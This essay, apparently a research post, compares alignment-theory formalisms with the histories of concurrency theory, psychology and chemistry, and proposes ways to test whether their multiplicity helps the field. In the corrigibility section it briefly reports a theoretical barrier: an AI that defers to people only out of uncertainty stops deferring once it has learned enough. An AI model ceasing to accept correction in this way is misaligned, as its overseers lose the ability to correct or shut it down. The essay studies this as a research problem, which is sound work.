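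The rivals disagreed about when two systems count as the same. Suppose two drinks machines each take a coin and then give tea or coffee. One lets the customer choose after paying. The other selects the drink itself, with no visible sign, as it takes the coin. Both can produce the same sequences of events, so a theory that compares only sequences treats them as identical. Milner used a finer test, bisimulation, which requires the two machines to have matching options at every step. Under this test they differ. Petri's followers also distinguished two events happening independently from the same events happening in either order, which the best-known calculi did not.

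In the 1930s Alan Turing and others proved that several very different definitions of computation allow the same functions, which persuaded most mathematicians that the definitions had captured the right idea. Nobody has found a similar equivalence for concurrency. In *What are the fundamental structures of concurrency? We still don't know!*, Abramsky (2006) complained that it is too easy to invent another calculus, because researchers face too few constraints. He borrowed a comparison from the mathematician André Weil, who had reportedly likened finding definitions in number theory to carving very hard rock, and making definitions in another part of mathematics to sculpting in snow. Abramsky thought concurrency theorists were working in snow, with neither experiments nor established mathematical objects to constrain them.

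Alignment theorists choosing how to define agency or concepts have much the same difficulty, and inventing more definitions seems unlikely to resolve it.

Concurrency theory did develop translations between its models. Nielsen and Sassone's *Petri Nets and Other Models of Concurrency* collects formal relationships between Petri nets and several other models, and Winskel's *Relations in Concurrency* uses one mathematical construction to relate models in general. This work shows what each model keeps and what it ignores. But these relationships didn't establish which model was fundamental, so translation theorems between alignment formalisms may also fail to produce a common theory.

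The field still produced useful results. Abramsky once thought the number of calculi scandalous, but later came to see the tool-kits as the real product. Researchers took ideas such as bisimulation and automatic checking from particular theories and applied them elsewhere, including in computer security and biology. He compares these tools to the differential equations that physicists and engineers share, but regrets that the field has nothing like the great theories of physics.

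In computer security, for example, Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a procedure in 1978 by which two computers could prove their identities to each other. In the mid-1990s Gavin Lowe described it in Hoare's calculus and used a program to search the possible exchanges of messages. The program found that an intruder could pose as one of the parties. Researchers had missed this attack for 17 years, and Lowe's repair was short. He didn't need to know whether Hoare's calculus was the fundamental one, because it only had to describe this procedure accurately, and anyone could check the attack by following the messages.

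Singular learning theory is the alignment formalism best placed to produce tools in this way, because researchers can apply it to existing neural networks. For natural latents or infra-Bayesianism, someone would first have to find a task that matters now and that the formalism handles better than simpler methods do. Without such tasks, a field of competing definitions would share the disadvantages of concurrency theory but get few of its benefits.

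### Psychology's constructs and questionnaires

Psychologists study constructs, which are things they can't observe directly, such as job satisfaction or self-control. They estimate a construct with a measure, usually a questionnaire. Anyone can define a construct and write a questionnaire for it, and many people have.

*Read My Lips* (Bowling, Sessa and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the number of constructs in the psychology of work has more than doubled since 2013. *Psychological measures aren't toothbrushes* (Elson, Hussey and colleagues, 2023) found that researchers across psychology use most measures only once or twice and have not been settling on fewer over time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Measurement Matters*, a review of 35 articles from one leading journal in 2014 found 433 scales, or about twelve per article. For about half of those scales,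 the articles cited no study of whether the scale measures what it is supposed to.

Inconsistent naming makes the problem worse. In one database, Elson and colleagues found 19 different tests called "theory of planned behavior questionnaire" and 15 called "job satisfaction scale." In psychology, the jingle fallacy is assuming that two measures with the same name measure the same thing, and the jangle fallacy is assuming that measures with different names measure different things. The two definitions of "natural latent" are a small case of the jingle fallacy in alignment theory.

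Random measurement error can hide duplication even from careful researchers. Suppose two questionnaires measure exactly the same construct, but 30 per cent of the variation in each set of scores is unrelated random error. The scores will then correlate at only 0.7, so the questionnaires look related but distinct. Bowling and colleagues think this kind of error produces more redundant constructs than vague definitions do. They also blame incentives, because a paper that introduces a popular construct can collect thousands of citations. Duplication can also happen when teams work on similar ideas at the same time. Between 2000 and 2002, separate teams who probably didn't know of one another's work introduced "abusive supervision", "workplace incivility" and "social undermining", which overlap considerably.

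Personality research is the main exception, and Bowling and colleagues use it to argue that proliferation can help at first. Over several decades psychologists proposed traits such as "will to achieve", "dependability", "prudence" and "self-control", which most researchers now treat as aspects of conscientiousness, one of the five traits in the five-factor model. The early variety let psychologists approach the same trait from many directions. They could also test the proposals in the same way, by having the same people rated on many traits and checking which ratings rose and fell together. In 1961, Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal found the same five groups of traits in ratings from eight samples.

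Psychologists disagree about what to do outside personality research. Bowling and colleagues want a temporary halt to new constructs in their field. Elson and colleagues would have journals require anyone who introduces a measure to show that it isn't redundant. Iliescu, Greiff and colleagues reply in *Proliferation of measures contributes to advancing psychological science* (2024) that variety is a normal part of science, that it helps researchers develop theories, and that restricting it might slow progress. The personality case partly supports both sides. Variety was useful there, but agreement took decades, and most of psychology still hasn't reached it.

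Language models may make the overlap easier to see. Wulff and Mata used them to turn more than 4,000 questionnaire items from 459 measures into numerical representations of meaning. These let them predict how closely people's scores on two measures would correlate and flag jingle and jangle cases. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* proposes mapping psychological constructs in general this way. The method suits questionnaires because a question's wording largely determines what it measures. The wording of a mathematical definition is a much poorer guide to its content, and it took proofs to connect natural latents with condensation.

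### Comparing the four cases

The sizes in the table are rough guesses, except that Schummer calls chemistry the dominant science in Europe at the time.

| Field | Shared data or test problems | Translations between formalisms | Size | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic chemistry | Yes, in the laboratory | Partly, through valency | Very large for its time | About 50 years to agree on formulas, and 80 to explain electrolysis |
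| Uncertainty in AI | Yes, diagnosis programs and small puzzles | Yes, certainty factors into probability | Probably hundreds | About 15 years |
| Concurrency theory | Some, such as security procedures | Yes, many | Probably hundreds | About 60 years so far, without a common foundation |
| Psychology | Rarely, except in research on personality | Few until recently | Tens of thousands | Decades for personality, with no sign of agreement overall |

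Researchers reached agreement where rival accounts had to explain the same observations. The clearest evidence comes from within psychology, where personality researchers had similar training and incentives to the rest of the field but measured many competing traits on the same people. Comparisons between whole fields are harder to interpret. Chemistry and concurrency theory differ in so many ways that shared data may not have caused their different outcomes. Some subjects may also be easier, which would make it easier both to find common tests and to agree.

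Translating between formalisms seems to help, but it isn't enough to produce agreement. It exposed the hidden assumption in certainty factors, which helped end a dispute, but concurrency theorists translated widely and still have no common foundation. Size doesn't guarantee agreement either, since psychology is by far the largest of the four fields and still lacks it.

The fastest agreement on a formalism took about 15 years, in a field that was many times larger than alignment theory and had working programs to test. A dozen alignment theorists can't expect to reach agreement that fast by waiting. The German dispute over phlogiston ended faster, but only because the two sides had already agreed which experiment mattered.

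These cases are ones that people remember, and people remember successes. Suppose that 100 young fields had many formalisms and only 10 of them reached a good theory. If historians wrote about nine of the 10 successes and nine of the 90 failures, a reader would find 18 histories, half of them successful, and would badly overestimate the true success rate of 10 per cent. Including concurrency theory and psychology makes the sample a little less skewed towards successes, but both fields are still active and well funded. A field that split into six schools and then lost its researchers would probably have no written history.

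Chang has made a similar complaint about his own profession. According to *The Tory Interpretation of History* (Gordin, 2014), he accuses historians of a "closure obsession" that leads them to neglect early electrochemistry because so little was resolved. Gordin also points out that Chang judges past chemists himself and sympathizes with the losers. Hindsight can influence such judgments too. A historian who knows about electrons can pick out the version of phlogiston that resembles them, but a chemist in 1790 had no way to tell it from the others.

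A fair test would also need to include fields that agreed early. Some of them presumably prospered, and others may have settled on an error, as ulcer researchers did when they concentrated on acid. All four fields discussed here had many formalisms, so they don't show what would have happened if chemists had adopted a single system in 1820.

When Arrhenius brought his professor, Per Cleve, a new theory of electrical conduction, Cleve called it very interesting and said goodbye. He later explained that so many theories appear, and so few last, that he had expected this one to disappear too. Cleve was probably right about most theories, but chemists retell this story because he was wrong about Arrhenius, and nobody collects stories about the students he was right to dismiss.

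## What evidence could settle the question for alignment theory?

Evidence from alignment theory itself would be more direct than histories of other fields, which can't show how alignment theory would do with fewer formalisms. Theorists could collect much of this evidence in a few months. The table lists five kinds of evidence and what each side should expect to find. The effort estimates are rough guesses.

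| Evidence | If many formalisms help | If many formalisms hinder | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of two formalisms | They produce theorems that neither side had | They find the same theorems twice, or nothing in common | Weeks or months per pair |
| Borrowing | Proofs increasingly use theorems from other formalisms | Papers mention other formalisms as background or not at all | A few weeks for the whole field |
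| Shared problems | Schools name the same problems and attack them differently | Each school names problems that suit its own methods | One survey, then years of waiting for solutions |
| An audit for earlier equivalents | Duplicates are no more common than in neighbouring fields | Duplicates are more common, and many are between alignment formalisms | Several specialists for a month or two |
| Forecasts | Researchers test the options and then converge | The number of formalisms keeps growing | Little work, but years of waiting |

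Funding programmes offer a sixth kind of evidence, which is harder to interpret because the programmes differ in so many ways.

### Comparing formalisms in pairs

Six formalisms make 15 pairs, and natural latents and condensation seem to be the only pair anyone has compared in detail. The results fit both sides' predictions. Gillen and Chiang found that the two groups had separately proved the same theorem, as critics would expect. They also showed how to extract many natural latents from a single condensation, a result that neither theory had included.

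A new result proved using the link would be stronger evidence for variety, but there isn't clearly one yet. Eisenstat's *Research directions in condensation* mentions the comparison as background reading, but its open problems are about condensation alone. Chiang had more results, which the two ran out of time to write up.

The other 14 pairs aren't equally worth comparing. Logical induction and singular learning theory may have nothing in common, and finding that out would be weak evidence about whether the field has too many formalisms. Natural latents and factored sets are a more promising pair. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) aims to represent probabilistic and deterministic relationships together, at every level of abstraction. A natural latent involves both, since mediation is a probabilistic condition and exact redundancy is a deterministic one.

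A short example shows what a comparison might give. Suppose every possible world combines three independent factors, a, m and n. X₁ consists of a and m, and X₂ consists of a and n. Once a is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, whatever the probabilities of the factors. Garrabrant and colleagues call this structural independence and prove it equivalent to ordinary independence in every distribution that treats the factors as independent. So a is a natural latent under all of those distributions, whereas the usual definition covers one distribution at a time.

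That could help an infra-Bayesian agent, which holds a set of distributions and may find that no variable is a natural latent under all of them. However, infra-Bayesian agents normally use convex sets, which also contain every mixture of their members. Suppose the bits m and n are independent under each of two distributions, and each equals 1 with probability 0.9 under the first and 0.1 under the second. In an even mixture of the two, each bit equals 1 half the time, but both equal 1 in 41 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent if they were independent. Because the bits are now correlated, a no longer explains everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. A few lines of arithmetic are thus enough to find a plausible link between three formalisms and a definite obstacle to it, though overcoming the obstacle could take much longer.

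Theorists could also compare some formalisms before the duplicated work is finished. In 2024 Wentworth and Lorell developed a version of natural latents for Solomonoff inductors, idealised predictors that favour hypotheses with short programs. Eisenstat is developing Kolmogorov condensation, which uses the lengths of programs instead of probabilities. *Convergence of abstractions*, by the research group Dovetail, lists "an algorithmic theory of abstractions" among the group's research directions and discusses Wentworth's work alongside it. All three groups are asking which concepts different minds would share, and they use much the same branch of mathematics. The field is handling its variety well if they work out how their theories are related within a few months, but critics will have another example of duplicated work if an outsider does it in 2028.

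### Whether proofs borrow

None of the five references in Wentworth and Lorell's September 2025 paper is about another alignment formalism. The paper cites Quine, Pearl, a method for finding interpretable features in language models, an argument that neural networks converge on similar representations, and a blog post about merging models.

In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth uses singular learning theory informally, without applying any of its theorems. He says that it, "or something like it", is probably a necessary tool for finding out how a network represents patterns in the world. He values it for giving the right mental picture of what it means for a network to learn something, and he recommends a video over the technical literature to readers who only want that picture.

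One reader thought that even the picture was partly wrong. Basic singular learning theory describes a Bayesian learner, which considers every possible setting of the network's parameters, whereas real training moves step by step from one setting to a nearby one. Suppose a solution has 1,000 parts and is useless until all of them are in place. The reader expects step-by-step training to need a number of steps exponential in the number of parts, which is no better than wandering at random. If the network can learn the parts in useful chunks of at most 50, the number of steps is exponential only in the chunk size. The solutions a network can learn therefore depend on the route to them, which the basic theory leaves out. Researchers get this kind of criticism only when they use an idea that people outside their own school understand.

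Counting shared authors instead of shared theorems would make the formalisms look more connected, since Garrabrant and Eisenstat have each worked on more than one. But two formalisms can share an author without sharing any theorems.

A proper count of borrowing between formalisms would sort each paper's references into background reading, borrowed definitions, and theorems used in a proof. The literature is small enough that one person could do this in a few weeks. The result would need a baseline, such as borrowing between fields of mathematics, where specialists also go years without using one another's theorems. The trend would probably be more informative than the level. If the variety of formalisms is supplying parts for a later synthesis, borrowing should increase as they mature.

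### Whether the schools share problems

Kwa argues that a school wins by solving problems its rivals care about, and has suggested some problems for a common list. One is to find a sound definition of a goal with limited scope, such as fetching a coffee without trying to control everything that might interfere. Another is to find a mathematical model of agents that has the good properties of logical inductors and several other good properties. A third is to determine whether agents that don't rank every pair of options can be both capable and corrigible, meaning that they let people correct them or switch them off.

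The history of corrigibility shows that different schools can come to work on the same problem. Researchers at MIRI tried to formalise corrigibility and found it incompatible with expected utility maximisation. Wentworth mostly ignored it because he saw the lists of desired properties as a "grab-bag of tricks" rather than a single concept. Yudkowsky then argued that people value some aspects of corrigibility, so anyone who tries to express human values mathematically will face the same difficulties. This persuaded Wentworth in 2022 that the problem was worth thinking about, and in 2024 he and Lorell proposed their own notion of corrigibility.

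They still disagreed about how much MIRI had shown. Wentworth thought the old results amounted to a few attempted hacks that hadn't worked, plus one real barrier: an AI system that defers to people only because it is unsure what they want will stop deferring once it has learned enough. He suspected the barrier showed a mistake in how MIRI had modelled the AI system. None of the six formalisms has yet produced an account of corrigibility or limited goals that the other schools accept.

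A survey could measure how far the schools agree on what the problems are. Iliad's *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* invited applications for a conference of about 35 people in March 2026, on topics including logical induction, abstractions, causality and decision theory. Iliad, which organises meetings on the mathematics of alignment, also planned a meeting for 150 to 200 people that August, with topics including singular learning theory. A questionnaire at both meetings would reach a large part of the field.

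The organisers could offer 20 candidate problems and ask everyone to pick the five most important. Two people choosing at random would share 1.25 problems on average. If people from different schools overlap no more than that, a paradigm can't yet form in the way Kuhn described, because no solution would impress everyone. The organisers should also ask each person what result would make them abandon their own formalism, so that the schools could agree on a decisive test in advance, as the German chemists did over phlogiston.

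People who attend these meetings are probably more interested in other schools than those who stay home, so the survey would overstate agreement. It is also easier to list a problem than to work on it.

### A blind audit

Infra-Bayesianism and natural latents both turned out to have close relatives in older literature, but people checked them because they already suspected this, so the two cases don't show how common reinvention is across alignment theory. To measure that, researchers would have to restate all the field's published theorems in standard notation, remove the names, and mix them with theorems from journals in neighbouring fields. Specialists in subjects such as information theory, economics and learning theory would then look for earlier equivalents without knowing where each theorem came from.

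Specialists will miss some equivalents, but if two of them search separately, we can estimate how many. Suppose one finds equivalents for 12 theorems, the other finds them for 10, and six are on both lists. The second specialist found half of the first one's 12, which suggests that he finds about half of all equivalents. The total would then be about 20. Together the two found 16, so they missed about four. If some equivalents are easy for everyone to spot, the true total is higher.

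The auditors would need to record whether each earlier version comes from academic literature or from another alignment formalism. If nearly all come from academic literature, alignment theorists should read more widely, and having fewer formalisms wouldn't help much. Many duplicates between alignment formalisms would be much stronger evidence for the critics.

Auditors would also have to judge conditions, theorems and applications separately. For example, the two conditions for a natural latent are old, but the theorem about translating between two minds is new. Language models could do much of the searching, but a model trained on the original forum posts might recognise a theorem even without its name, so people would still have to do the blind part of the audit.

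### Wentworth's forecasts

At the end of 2021, Wentworth predicted that by the end of 2026 alignment would move from a "basically-preparadigmatic state" to one with a general roadmap and set of tools. In *The Plan − 2022 Update*, Wentworth (2022) was more hopeful after the first year. He wrote that he, Christiano and Garrabrant had "all basically converged to working on roughly the same problem", which was abstraction, or how to match the concepts in one system to those in another. He called such convergence "a standard hallmark of a proto-paradigm". He also thought that researchers who study the insides of neural networks were approaching the same problem experimentally. He gave a 40 per cent chance that within one to two years the alignment field would work mainly on decoding the internal language of neural networks.

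Two years later he wrote that much of his optimism had come from the hope that the field would soon acquire a paradigm, and that he had "largely given up on that hope". In 2021 he had given his plan a better than even chance of working before AI killed everyone, but by the end of 2024 he said the probability of a good outcome was definitely below 50 per cent.

The outcome Wentworth gave a 40 per cent chance seems not to have happened. In the 2025 survey, 100 to 200 people were working on reverse engineering neural networks, which is a lot for one line of work but far from most of the field. This is weak evidence against the forecast, because someone who was undecided between Wentworth's 40 per cent and a sceptic's 10 per cent should move only to 60:40 in favour of the sceptic.

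Wentworth's claim that theorists were converging on one problem has held up better. When a reader asked at the time which part of Garrabrant's work he meant, Wentworth answered that Garrabrant hadn't published much on the subject but that the two had discussed it in person. In December 2024, Garrabrant and his co-authors published *Factored space models*, subtitled "Towards causality between levels of abstraction". Eisenstat and Dovetail have since proposed their own approaches to abstraction.

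These researchers agree on a problem but not on the mathematics. At the end of 2025 Wentworth described natural latents as a "foothold" and the search for the next one as "wide open, very exploratory". One reader replied that natural latents didn't look like much progress, and compared Wentworth's method to that of the Aristotelians, whom Francis Bacon criticised for jumping from a few examples to a general theory. So far, the number of formalisms has grown even as researchers have converged on a problem. Defenders of variety would expect this at an early stage, while critics would expect it to continue indefinitely.

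Better forecasts would distinguish the two views. Each side could state its probability that, by the end of 2028, a published proof in one formalism will rely on a theorem from another, or that two of the groups with algorithmic theories of concepts will have merged their work. Forecasts on a few dozen questions with answers this clear would be better evidence than one person's changing mood.

### Funding programmes

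If some funders back many approaches and others back a common language, their results might show which policy works better. Britain has a large programme of each kind, though they match the two sides of the argument less closely than one might expect.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project for an international group of funders. Its first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101 applications based on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capability. The winners include economists studying how rules and incentives could control AI systems, and physicists who want to make the outcome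 of training more predictable.

UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets out the two questions that the project's work has in common: how to prevent AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try, and how to design systems that don't try. Applicants can use any mathematics that helps with either. This is close to what Ammann recommended in 2023, when she wanted agent foundations to be broad in its methods and narrow in its questions, but the project's questions are so general that almost any formalism fits them. The institute planned to open another round in summer 2026 but now says that a similar programme that year is unlikely. The first round's projects are too recent to judge.

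The other programme is *Safeguarded AI*, run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency that funds ambitious research. It has £59 million for tools that AI agents can use to model important systems and prove them safe. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, which are meant to produce "a single artefact", a dissertation-length definition of languages for describing systems, safety requirements and proofs.

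Although that sounds like the policy the critics want, Ammann, who now directs the programme, hasn't abandoned variety. In the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann (2026) argues that adopting any single modelling language would limit what the tools could be used for. She wants a common foundation on which people can express and combine many such languages, and compares it to the relational model of 1970, on which most database software still rests. The foundation has to handle both ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty, where the evidence doesn't support a single probability. Infra-Bayesianism was designed for this second case.

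Some of the 22 projects in ARIA's programme are good tests of whether rival formalisms can share a foundation. One concerns Petri nets and another event structures, which are competing models from concurrency theory, a field that has looked for a common foundation for decades. A third uses computational mechanics, the theory behind Crutchfield's causal states and an older relative of natural latents. Two more concern string diagrams, which represent processes as boxes joined by wires. Wentworth, who isn't part of the programme, lists string diagrams among his next problems because he wants to know why people use them to describe so many kinds of system. Whether he uses ARIA's mathematics or develops his own will be a useful test of borrowing between research programmes.

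Kosoy's learning-theoretic project is one of seven that ARIA marks as closed, which may mean only that the grant ended. The programme ends in late 2027, so it is too early to say whether the single artefact will work.

The programme's plans have also changed for reasons unrelated to formalisms. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, wrote that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. ARIA cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research, for which he would probably have chosen none of the applicants, and moved that phase's £18 million to the tools. It later dropped a planned call for projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. If ARIA's common foundation succeeds, stronger AI could be the reason.

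Research residencies are a third kind of programme. Gillen and Chiang compared natural latents with condensation at a residency run by PIBBSS and Iliad. Iliad's *Announcement* of its 2026 programmes describes that residency as a pilot. Its successors, both in London, are the Iliad Intensive, which is a month-long taught course, and a three-month fellowship for mentored research. The course includes learning theory, interpretability and agent foundations, so its graduates should be better able to compare formalisms. But Iliad doesn't list such comparisons among the fellowship's aims, and no large funder seems to pay for them specifically.

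The three kinds of programme don't make a clean natural experiment because they overlap and have different goals. ARIA is one of the Alignment Project's funders, and Ammann co-founded PIBBSS. ARIA could also succeed completely at verifying software without addressing what an agent is.

A funder could run a better experiment by paying for comparisons at random. Suppose it funds 60 projects and gives 30 of them, chosen by lot, extra money to hire somebody to relate their results to another project's. After three years it counts the projects in each half that have produced a result another team uses. If the counts are three without the extra money and 12 with it, a difference that large would arise by chance less than 2 per cent of the time. If they are three and six, the difference could easily be due to chance. This would test whether comparisons are worth paying for, but not how many formalisms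 a field should have.

### What the evidence would still leave out

An experiment on the number of formalisms would need several alignment fields, some with many formalisms and others with few, but there is only one field. Suppose theorists agree in 2030 on a descendant of condensation. Because condensation came late, defenders of variety will say that a field which had settled on logical induction in 2016 might never have found it. Critics will reply that a field with fewer distractions could have found it by 2020. Both could be right, and no later discovery would show what would have happened with fewer formalisms.

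The schools also disagree about what counts as success, and in Michelini and Osorio's model, whether variety helped depended on whose standard was used. An agreed list of problems would reduce this difficulty, but the choice of problems could favour one school. If the list puts translating concepts between minds first, natural latents and condensation will look successful and infra-Bayesianism irrelevant. The ranking will be reversed if the top problem is performing well in a world too complex to model.

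Researchers could avoid choosing a winner by asking which results would survive whichever school wins. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that their theorem could help answer this question in science generally. If an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and its concepts are natural latents over those parts, then any new theory that explains all the interactions between the parts must also be able to express the old concepts. Scientists could therefore check that their concepts will carry over into such a theory before anyone has invented it. But the check requires a theory that makes correct predictions, and of the six formalisms, only singular learning theory is close to making them about real AI systems.
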